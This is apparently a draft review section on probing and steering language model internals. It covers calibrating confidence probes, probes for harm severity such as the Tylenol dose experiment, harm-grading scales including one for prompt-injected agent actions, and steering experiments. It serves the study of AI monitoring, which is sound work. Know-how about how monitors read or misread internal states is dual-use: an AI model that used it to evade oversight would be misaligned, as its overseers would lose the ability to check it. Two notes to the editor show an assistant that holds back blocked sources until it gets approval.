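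A probe may also repeat information already in the model's output probabilities. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions, where the probability a model gives its chosen option is an obvious measure of confidence. Adding activations to this probability raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.77 for SmolLM3-3B. For models from Meta and Mistral, the gains were only about 0.003 and 0.005. Activations therefore help most when the output probability is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right.

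Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe was well calibrated overall but missed many wrong answers, giving them a reading of at least 0.5. To see which ones, they restarted each failed solution from several points and counted how often the new continuations succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of failures in which one step ruined a solution that could still have succeeded, and 47% of failures in which the solution stayed recoverable to the end. Even a well-calibrated probe can miss failures at this threshold. If it gives 100 answers a reading of 0.8, about 20 of them should be wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 misses them all.

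### Platt scaling

Researchers can correct an overconfident probe without retraining it. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw score s, before it becomes a probability, and fits two numbers, a and c, to labelled answers that were not used to train the probe:

p = σ(a·s + c)

The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and c shifts them all up or down. For example, with a = 0.5 and c = 0, a reading of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a reading of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.50 stays the same. As long as a is positive, the order of the readings doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, fits only a. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more data.

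Shi and colleagues applied Platt scaling to two probes that predict whether a completed answer from Qwen3.5-9B is correct.

| Probe | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Scaling roughly halved the linear probe's calibration error and cut the other probe's by more than two thirds. The Brier scores improved much less, because they also depend on how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones. After scaling, the linear probe had the higher calibration error but the better Brier score.

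A Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, trained probes to predict the share of sampled continuations that reached the correct answer. The Brier score improved from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. But larger models are right more often. On single answers, always predicting the model's accuracy scores 0.16 if the model is right 80% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, so the improvement may not come from the probe.

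Shi and colleagues also warn that pooling datasets can hide calibration error. For confidence measures based on models' outputs, scaling lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. In the example with geography and chemistry, a reading of 0.7 for every question has a pooled ECE of zero, but it is 0.2 too low for geography and 0.2 too high for chemistry, so someone who uses the probe only for chemistry gets the full 0.2 error.

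### New datasets

A probe can keep its ranking on a new dataset and still lose its calibration. Suppose it is calibrated on questions that a model gets right 60% of the time, and the model gets only 20% right on a new dataset. If right and wrong answers each produce the same spread of readings as before, the odds of being right are a sixth of what each reading implies:

(0.2/0.8) / (0.6/0.4) = 1/6

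An answer with a reading of 0.7 is then right only 28% of the time, although AUROC is unchanged. Fitting a new value of c fixes this, and fitting one number requires far fewer labelled answers than training a new probe.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera news. The study also trained probes on ordinary mathematics problems and tested them on problems from two competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Probes on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. Probes on a version of the model trained to be accurate and well calibrated had better ranking (AUROC 0.929) but worse calibration (ECE 0.143). Both AUROCs pool the two competitions, so part of each may come from recognising which competition a problem belongs to. Probes trained on random labels or shuffled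 activations stayed near chance.

Rescaling the readings can't repair a failed ranking, such as the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found when they moved from trivia to GSM8K. At best, Platt scaling would give every question nearly the same probability, close to the model's average accuracy. The ECE would then be low, but the probabilities wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

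## Severity of harm, tested by changing one number

Researchers can estimate a model's chance of being right by counting its right answers, but they have no such count for severity. A probe that seems to detect danger may only detect alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

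A stricter test keeps the wording fixed and changes a single number. Taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol) is ordinary, while taking 9,000 mg at once is an emergency. If the reading is higher for the larger dose, alarming words cannot be the cause, because the two prompts differ only in the number. The larger number itself could still raise the reading, so the test also needs a sentence in which the same numbers are harmless.

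### Why averaged word vectors fail this test

Averaged word vectors reproduced a good part of the results on dates and places. They cannot reproduce a response to dose that disappears in a harmless sentence. Take a prompt of n words, one of which is the number z. Let e(z) be the number's fixed vector and c the sum of the vectors for all the other words. A linear probe on the average then gives

reading(z) = w·(c + e(z))/n + b

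and the change between two doses is

reading(9,000) − reading(1,000) = w·(e(9,000) − e(1,000))/n

The other words cancel out, so the change depends only on the two numbers and the length of the prompt. In the experiment described below, the Tylenol prompt has 26 words and a matching prompt about walking has 24. A probe on averaged word vectors would therefore respond about 8% more strongly to extra steps than to extra milligrams, whatever its weights. A system that responds only to the extra milligrams has to combine the number with the words around it. A positive result is therefore better evidence than plain decoding that a reading reflects the meaning of the whole sentence.

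A network could still respond to the number without estimating how bad the outcome would be. Texts that mention 9,000 mg of a painkiller probably often mention overdoses too, and the network could have learned only that association. Testing unusual doses and less familiar drugs makes this shortcut less useful.

### From emotion stories to 1,036 directions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran the Tylenol experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had a language model write stories about emotions, then computed each emotion's direction from the activations on that emotion's stories, relative to the mean for all the other emotions. They then changed the Tylenol dose in an otherwise fixed prompt and checked whether the readings changed before Claude began its reply. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) describe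 the method and repeat the experiment on open models in *From Stories to Features*.

Scherbakov and colleagues object to using the other emotions as the baseline. Most emotion words are negative, so a direction for "calm" built this way largely points from negative to positive feeling in general. A change along it could mean only that the prompt has become more unpleasant. The stories for different emotions also come from separate requests, so they can differ in topic and style. Removing the directions along which neutral text varies reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

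Their own method pairs each concept with a named opposite, such as honesty with deception. For each pair, a language model writes a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each side. The direction is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, excluding the first 50 tokens of each story.

The reading is the cosine between this direction and an activation. The dataset has 1,036 pairs with 1,000 stories for each side, or about two million stories, in five languages and ten genres. It cost roughly $500 to generate.

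The amount of data matters more for graded readings than for classification. With only eight stories per side, the directions separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions built from different sets of that size differed considerably, with a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the cosine was above 0.99. A direction fitted to a few examples can therefore classify well even though its readings on a new kind of prompt depend heavily on which examples were used.

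The stories carry yes-or-no labels, not grades, so the dose experiment also tests whether the scores behave like amounts.

### Three drugs and a walk

Scherbakov and colleagues used the original study's Tylenol prompt, in which a cheerful user reports taking a dose, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. They added prompts about cough syrup and ibuprofen, and a prompt about walking to control for the effect of larger numbers.

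| Prompt | Amounts | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, pain gone, wants more | 1,000 to 9,000 mg | 9 |
| Cough syrup, pain gone, wants more | 100 to 900 ml | 9 |
| Ibuprofen for back pain | 100 to 19,200 mg | 14 |
| Steps walked, pain gone, wants to do more | 1,000 to 9,000 steps | 9 |

They ran the prompts through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, in a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. For each model they plotted two directions that responded strongly to the drugs and one random direction. In all three models, the readings on the two chosen directions rose with the dose but barely changed on the walking prompt. The readings on the random direction also barely changed.

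The walking prompt closely matches the Tylenol prompt, with the same nine numbers and nearly the same words. Every amount in both prompts has four digits, so the comparison also avoids the jumps that Cacioli found when a number gains a digit. The ibuprofen doses range from three digits to five, so such a jump could contribute to their curve, and no control covers the same range. But the ibuprofen prompt doesn't mention feeling great or wanting more, so a response to it cannot come from the clash between a cheerful user and a dangerous dose.

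The shape of the curves could be more informative than their direction. The usual limit for adults is 4,000 mg of Tylenol a day, so danger changes little between 1,000 and 2,000 mg and a great deal at higher doses. If the reading instead tracked a logarithmic code for the number, it would change about six times as much between 1,000 and 2,000 mg as between 8,000 and 9,000 mg. A reading that stayed flat at low doses and then climbed would therefore be hard to explain by the size of the number. A steady rise would not show whether the model combines the dose with a threshold for danger or treats larger amounts of any drug as worse.

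### Picking the strongest of 1,036

The plotted directions were not chosen in advance. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much each of the 1,036 readings changed between the lowest and the highest amount, and gave each direction the score

(Δ Tylenol + Δ ibuprofen + Δ cough syrup)/3 − Δ steps

They then showed the two directions with the highest scores in each model. This favours directions that rise with the drugs and do not rise with the steps, so the plotted contrast comes partly from the selection. Even if all 1,036 scores were independent noise, the highest would on average lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Many of the concepts are related, so there were effectively fewer independent tries, but some of the plotted effect could still be luck.

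The random direction is a weak comparison because it is a single draw, while the plotted directions are the best of many. It is also unlikely to respond to anything. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and a given activation is typically about 0.016, whereas a direction built from stories lies where activations vary. The other thousand or so story directions would be a fairer baseline. If the direction for formal versus casual language rose nearly as much as the plotted ones, the effect would have little to do with danger.

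Scherbakov and colleagues could address part of this with the data they already have. They could choose directions using Tylenol and ibuprofen and test them on cough syrup, or choose concept pairs on Qwen and test them on Llama and Gemma. The intermediate doses are also informative, because the selection used only the two ends of each range.

In a stronger, preregistered test, researchers would write down their hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. They would specify the direction, the layer, the token and the smallest change that counts as a success. The dataset includes obvious candidates for the direction, such as physical violence versus physical safety. The test would also use new substances and new sentences.

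The most useful addition would be prompts in which a larger number means less danger, such as the hours since the last dose or the distance from a fire. As these numbers rise, a reading of severity should fall, while a reading that tracks the size of any number in a medical or alarming sentence would rise. The walking prompt cannot be used to detect that mistake because walking is harmless at every value in it.

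### Fear and severity

Even a perfect result would show only that some concept tracks the dose, and that concept might not be severity. Among emotions, fear is the most obvious candidate, but fear doesn't always match severity. People fear many things that do little damage, such as spiders, and calmly describe some deadly things, such as a slow gas leak.

In another experiment in *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov and colleagues gave three models coding tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. The fear reading rose in all three as they kept trying, although a failed test harms nobody. A monitor that used this reading to measure harm would therefore have raised its estimate in error. The result is only descriptive, because the researchers chose the layer and token for each model to make a different pattern as clear as possible.

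A direction's name is also an imperfect guide to what raises its readings. To check the names, Scherbakov and colleagues searched chat logs and web text for the passages with the strongest readings on each side of each pair, and had another language model judge them. Only about half of the top-ranked candidates contained a marked phrase that clearly expressed the intended concept. The researchers caution that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

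A reading taken at the last token before the reply is also ambiguous, because the activation there contains information about both the user's message and the coming answer. A large overdose calls for a worried answer, so readings along a direction that tracks a worried tone would rise with the dose too. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* cites prior evidence that harmfulness and refusal lie along separate directions, with harmfulness appearing earlier. Readings taken at the dose itself, or at the end of the user's sentence, could help separate the model's assessment of the danger from its preparation of a reply.

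The biggest gap for monitoring is that the experiment doesn't compare readings across prompts. It tests whether 9,000 mg of Tylenol reads higher than 1,000 mg, but a monitor has to compare an overdose with a threat, a scam or a faulty ladder. *From Stories to Features* plots each curve as a change from its own lowest amount, which removes each prompt's starting level. The plots therefore cannot show whether a dangerous dose of Tylenol reads higher than a harmless walk, let alone whether equal readings for two drugs mean equal harm. Comparing harm across prompts requires severity grades that cover many kinds of harm.

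### Where severity grades come from

Most recent grades come from language models, and the scales measure different things.

OpenAI's scale combines the severity and likelihood of harm in a single grade. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, had a reasoning model grade the harmfulness of responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. By their rough descriptions, "high" covers both a harm of high worst-case severity and a moderate harm that is very likely. "Negligible" includes any harm that is extremely unlikely. A catastrophe with almost no chance of happening fits both descriptions, so the grader has to choose between them.

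The combined grade suits the study's purpose, which was to find out whether a new training method makes a model's failures less harmful. On prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's o3 were graded moderate or high, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A count of unsafe responses alone would have missed this difference. But the grades would make poor training labels for a severity probe, because nobody could tell whether a high reading meant a severe harm or a likely one. Yuan and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between graders on this scale.

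*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) keeps severity separate. Its benchmark tests whether language models can plan household tasks safely, and covers 41 causes of hazard, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of every cause from 1 to 10. Farag and colleagues averaged the two ratings and graded each cause as low (below 4), moderate (from 4), high (from 7) or severe (from 8.5).

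The two models' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, so they ranked the hazards in much the same order. One model could still have rated every hazard higher than the other, and then which hazards count as severe would depend on the model used. The two models may also agree because they learned from similar text.

In a small human check, three judges from the researchers' own organisation compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority vote matched the grades in 28 (93.3%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%. The hazards in each pair also had different grades, and some pairs were easy to judge because they compared a low hazard with a severe one. GPT-5.2 judged all pairs of hazards with different grades and agreed with the grades on 84% of them.

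*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades what an AI agent did after an attacker slipped instructions into its data. The seven levels depend on whether an action can be undone, whether it affects anyone other than the user and whether it gives someone new access. Permanently deleting the user's own file is level 3, sending something to an outsider is level 4, and a chain of increasingly serious actions is level 6. These rules are easy to check against a log, but they rank kinds of effect rather than amounts of damage, so deleting the only copy of a thesis gets a lower grade than sending a stranger a trivial calendar invitation.

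Three language models graded 188 of these episodes with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The mix of episodes explains much of that figure. A rule-based program that reads the logs placed 94 episodes at level 0, 79 at level 4, and 15 at all other levels, so the models mostly had to tell harmless episodes from ones with an outside effect. All three failed on the hardest distinction, grading every level 6 chain as level 4. Models with high agreement can therefore still make the same errors at the top of the scale, where a safety monitor most needs accurate labels.

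*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rates the severity of harm from 0 to 10 for requests that combine text and images. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. GPT-4o scored the plainly worded requests, and versions that disguise the same intent kept the same scores. This is useful for training a probe because severity stays fixed while the wording changes.

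| Source | Grades | What they measure | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 | Severity and likelihood together | None |
| Farag and colleagues | 4, from ratings of 1 to 10 | Severity of household hazards | 0.94 (Spearman, two models) |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 7 | Kind of effect of an agent's action | 0.91 (alpha, three models) |
| *MME-Safety* | 0 to 10 | Consequences of the intended harm | – |

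This agreement doesn't establish how far apart the grades are. The figures mostly concern order, so they are compatible with Vei and colleagues' conclusion that severity should be rated on an ordinal scale. Averages, however, depend on the distances between grades. On the 0 to 10 scale, two harms rated 5 have a higher mean than one rated 1 and one rated 8, even though only the second pair includes a death. Someone who counts a death as 50 times worse than a lasting injury would rank the second pair as more severe. Reporting the share in each grade, as Yuan and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it doesn't require distances.

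### Probes trained on harm grades

A brief literature search found no probe trained directly on graded harm labels. All the harm probes it found were trained on yes-or-no labels, including some whose makers had a finer scale.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a separate classifier to give each of a model's responses a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The study labeled responses with scores of 0.5 or more as toxic and the rest as non-toxic, then trained a logistic probe on the average activation over each response. Responses scoring 0.51 and 0.99 therefore got the same label. Training on the original scores would have kept that difference, but the resulting probe might still not have measured severity, because a classifier's score can reflect confidence that a comment is toxic. A mild insult can score as high as a vicious one if both are clearly toxic.

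*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains 55 probes, each to detect a different kind of harm, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten ordinary instructions as the safe baseline. The probes had high accuracy on held-out prompts, but they don't measure how severe the harm is.

The household hazards in *CAPSafe* could supply training data for a direct test. The benchmark's rules can generate more than 700,000 combinations of action and setting, but each combination takes its severity from one of only 41 causes. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the causes and recall their grades, much as a probe can memorise random tags for words. To rule this out, researchers would have to hold out whole causes from training, then check whether the probe ranks the unseen hazards correctly by severity. The dose prompts would make a good second test for the same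 probe, because a direction fitted to household hazards should not respond to milligrams of Tylenol unless it captures something about harm in general.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. The researcher's notes say the tool blocked the arXiv copy of Sofroniew et al., with an instruction not to use it or look for it at another address. The researcher then read the transformer-circuits.pub copy, searched for other accounts of its Figure 3, and asked you to check. I saw no answer, so I left out S5, S7 and S12 and described the Claude experiment only from Scherbakov et al. and your brief. As a result, the section is missing the other Figure 3 templates and the movements of "afraid" and "calm". They can go in if you clear those pages.

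## Changing the internal quantity and watching the output

A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes to match. The usual method is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The test has to look at the model's output, because adding a probe's own weights to an activation always raises the probe's reading:

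w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

The reading rises by α‖w‖² even if the network ignores w entirely.

### What a graded effect requires

Suppose a model normally states 60% confidence but states 90% after steering along a direction. The direction might adjust confidence by degrees, or it might just make the model sound sure. Steering at several strengths can distinguish the two, since stated confidence would change gradually in the first case and jump once in the second. The response should also be monotone, never reversing as the strength increases.

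Any large enough change to a model's activations can change what it writes, so researchers also need to steer with random vectors of the same length. As with the dose prompts, vectors fitted to unrelated quantities make a stricter comparison than random ones.

The push must also leave the rest of the output intact. McGrath and colleagues' warning about activations unlike any the network normally produces applies here. A model with such activations may give a different number only because it has stopped working properly. Measuring its performance on a task that the quantity should not affect helps to rule this out.

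### Birth years and populations

Gurnee and Tegmark's test of a single neuron covered only three works. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports a much larger test on Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. For each numeric property, Heinzerling and Inui chose 1,000 well-known people or places and asked each model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares to predict the model's answer from that activation, whether or not the answer was correct. Partial least squares returns a series of directions, called components.

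They then took 100 new names per property and added one component at a time to the activations, at 80 strengths. The strengths covered the range found in ordinary activations, which limits how strange the altered activations can be. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the table compares how well several components together predicted the model's answers with how regularly those answers changed with steering strength.

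| Property | R² of the reading | Spearman correlation, strength and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation was the hardest property to read and the easiest of these four to steer. This mismatch may come partly from the measures, because a few very high places can greatly lower R² but hardly affect a rank correlation. Longitude is also a special case because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

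As the internal quantity is changed in even steps, the model's answers stay in order more reliably than they stay evenly spaced. Steering along one component moved the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year from 1880 to 2012, passing through the correct 1902. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the unsteered model answered 40,000, and steering produced answers from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, with long plateaus separated by sudden jumps. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model tends to output numbers common in its training data, such as the population of the Earth.

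They checked specificity by steering along one property's direction and asking about another. Averaged over nine properties, the correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Some spillover is reasonable, because someone born later usually dies later. But much of the effect, especially in the smaller model, could come from a general direction for "a larger number". A severity direction would need the same check, since steering that raises a model's harm ratings might raise any rating.

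### Addition on a helix

Steering along a straight direction suits a quantity that lies on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied numbers that lie on a curve. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the activation at a number a as

h ≈ C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a fitted matrix. The first term moves along a line while the others go round in circles, so the whole shape is a generalised helix with nine terms.

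The circles allow addition by turning dials. On the dial with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. In 27 + 45, the 27 stands at 252 degrees and the 45 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of the digit 2. The dial with period 100 gives 97.2 + 162 = 259.2 degrees, the position of 72. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J carries this out in four steps:

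1. It places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The small networks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for each possible answer.

To test the first step, the researchers ran a prompt with a different first number, such as 63 + 45, and replaced the activation at 63 with the one the helix predicts for 27. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer to 27 + 45 rose. With the best layer for each method, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for nine principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect, so the helix's flexibility does not explain the result. Deleting the helix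 directions from GPT-J hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation at that token.

At the last token, a helix for a + b also restored the correct answer, and at some layers it did better than 27 principal components. This supports the third step, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the network combines the two helices. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well. The helix was less effective than principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

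These experiments replace one value with another instead of raising a strength, so they show that the model favours the particular answer the new value implies, not just that its answer moves in the right direction.

A good linear reading may reveal little about the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions along the line. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an exact sum needs an error below 0.5.

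### Counting characters in a line

Adding a multiple of a fixed direction to an activation can fail when the quantity's values lie along a curve. Suppose they lie on a circle and the current activation is (1, 0). Adding α units of the direction (0, 1), the tangent at that point, gives (1, α). Its angle is arctan α, which stays below 90 degrees however large α is, and the activation moves further off the circle as α increases. A better intervention moves the activation along the curve.

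In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed an internal quantity in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and observed the effect on its output. They studied text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. The input doesn't include a count of the characters already on the line, so the model must work it out.

Attention heads in the first two layers count the characters since the last line break. Each head estimates the number of tokens in that span, multiplies by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Their outputs add up to a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. At the line-break tokens, the model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.

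Other heads then compare the character count with the line width. Each head rotates one curve so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the previous line break as the text nears the edge. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. This boundary predicts real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

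Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that holds the count and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with a limit of 50 characters per line, where the current line had used 42 and the next word needed ten more. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count, repeating this for a range of counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of swap worked for the number of characters remaining.

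Here the model either breaks the line or continues it, so changing a graded quantity should switch the output at a threshold. If the next word needs ten characters and the line limit is 50, the model should break the line once the character count passes 40.

A linear probe read the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not represent the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They explain that a line would not work because an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If count and width each lay on a line, the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two match. On a curve, a rotation can create that peak. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found features that respond most at particular positions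 and have no simple linear trend.

### Stated confidence at seven strengths

Miao and Ungar provide the clearest series of steering strengths, in experiments that changed the confidence models state. They asked each question under 11 instruction conditions, ranging from warnings to be extremely uncertain to no instruction. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation when the model stated low confidence from the mean when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over all questions. Each difference compares activations for the same question, so the question's topic and difficulty cancel out.

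The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence without solving the problem, and added the direction while the models wrote the rating. At a strength of 1, the added vector would be as long as the average activation. The table gives the mean stated confidence, in percent, for four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. MATH contains competition problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

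| Strength | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Mistral-7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 52.6 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 82.1 | 61.4 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 62.8 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 64.1 |

Across all 12 combinations, confidence rose in 70 of the 72 steps from one strength to the next, with one tie and one drop of 0.2 points. This is good evidence of a graded effect, although the steps are uneven. For example, Mistral's confidence on MATH rose by 28 points in the first step and did not change in the fourth.

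Miao and Ungar do not report a test of steering along random directions. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because it would not normally raise confidence when steering one way and lower it when steering the other way. It is harder to rule out that the direction just favours large numbers. They steered at layers at least three quarters of the way through each model, where steering may act fairly directly on the choice of words. Asking the steered models for a different rating from 0 to 100, such as how interesting a problem is, would test this.

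A direction built from MATH alone also moved confidence on three other datasets. Without steering, however, Llama's confidence on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 48.5% in the main experiment and 18.7% in the transfer experiment. Something else in the set-up must have differed, so the trend within each experiment is more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

Steering did lower accuracy when the models solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same response. The more it shifted their confidence, the more accuracy fell.

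### Preferences at one strength

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion directions, built from stories as in the Tylenol experiment. They measured the effect on the model's preferences with Elo ratings, which turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into one number per option. They report shifts of +212 and −303 points, and a correlation of 0.85 across 35 directions.

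These are large effects. On the usual Elo scale, an option that gains 212 points against a formerly equal rival should win about 77% of their contests, and one that loses 303 points should win about 15%. The result is evidence that emotion directions affect preferences, but the experiment used only one strength, so it does not test whether the effect is graded. Half that strength might produce half the shift, nearly all of it or none, and a greater strength might even reverse it. The correlation doesn't resolve this because it compares different directions rather than different amounts of the same one.

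### Whether the best reading direction is the best steering direction

The direction that best reads a quantity can differ from the direction that changes it, because a probe also has to cancel interference from other features. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (z + n, n), where z is the quantity of interest and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels n, leaving z. But raising z alone by one unit changes the activation by (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights instead raises z by two units and lowers n by one, so the text would also become less formal.

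The most effective direction to push the activations also depends on what later layers use. If they use only the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) changes their input by 1, while an equal push along the probe's weights changes it by about 0.71.

Heinzerling and Inui give an example from a real model. For Popper's birth year, their first component was most closely related to the model's answers, but changing the fifth moved the answers more regularly, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for the first. At some negative strengths, changing the first component moved the answer back to 1619 and then forward to 1888. This example shows that the component most closely related to a model's answers can be worse for controlling them, but it covers only one person and one property, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

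A direction that predicts a quantity well does not necessarily change the output much when activations are pushed along it, so researchers have to test reading and steering separately. A monitor should use whichever direction predicts best on new cases, even if steering along it has little effect. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour should choose a direction by its effect on the output at several steering strengths. The choice matters a great deal for confidence, because Miao and Ungar found that the direction that predicts whether a model will be right is almost at right angles to the one that predicts how confident it says it is.

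---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S4, which is a copy of Sofroniew et al. from an address other than arXiv. The tool had blocked the arXiv copy with an instruction not to look for it at another address. I reported this in my note to the previous section and have seen no answer. I therefore based the paragraphs on the preference experiment on the figures in your brief and what the report already says, and I left the paper's name unmarked. The paragraphs don't specify which emotions produced the two shifts or which two measures the 0.85 relates. I can add both if you approve using S4.

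## Comparing probe readings with the model's own ratings

Anyone can ask a model to rate its confidence or the severity of a harm, but a probe needs labelled examples and access to activations, which companies that offer models only through a text interface do not provide. The extra work makes sense only if the probe's reading is better than the model's own rating. Most of the evidence concerns confidence, because researchers can check both numbers against how often the model is right.

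### Accuracy and stated confidence in the same activations

Miao and Ungar prompted models for an answer, for a confidence rating without an answer, or for both. A ridge probe on activations from the answer-only prompt predicted the empirical accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with a correlation of 0.80, although that prompt did not mention confidence. On test questions, its R² reached 0.55. Another probe, on activations from the rating-only prompt, predicted the model's stated confidence more accurately, with an R² of 0.85.

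The two probes' weights had a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that its ratings are poorly calibrated because it fails to use the accuracy information. But weights at right angles can still give related readings. The covariance between the readings w₁·h and w₂·h is

w₁ᵀΣw₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose two coordinates of h both fall as questions get harder. A probe that reads only one of them and a probe that reads only the other have a cosine of zero, yet their readings rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also fitted ten directions for each quantity and found an average angle of 76 to 80 degrees between the two sets, compared with 79 for random sets. That rules out much overlap among the weights, but it has the same limitation.

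A more direct test is to correlate the probe's readings with the model's own ratings. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, did this for five small Qwen2.5 models and found a correlation of only 0.086. Their probe predicted how much a model's sampled answers would agree with each other rather than whether they were correct, which may partly explain the low correlation.

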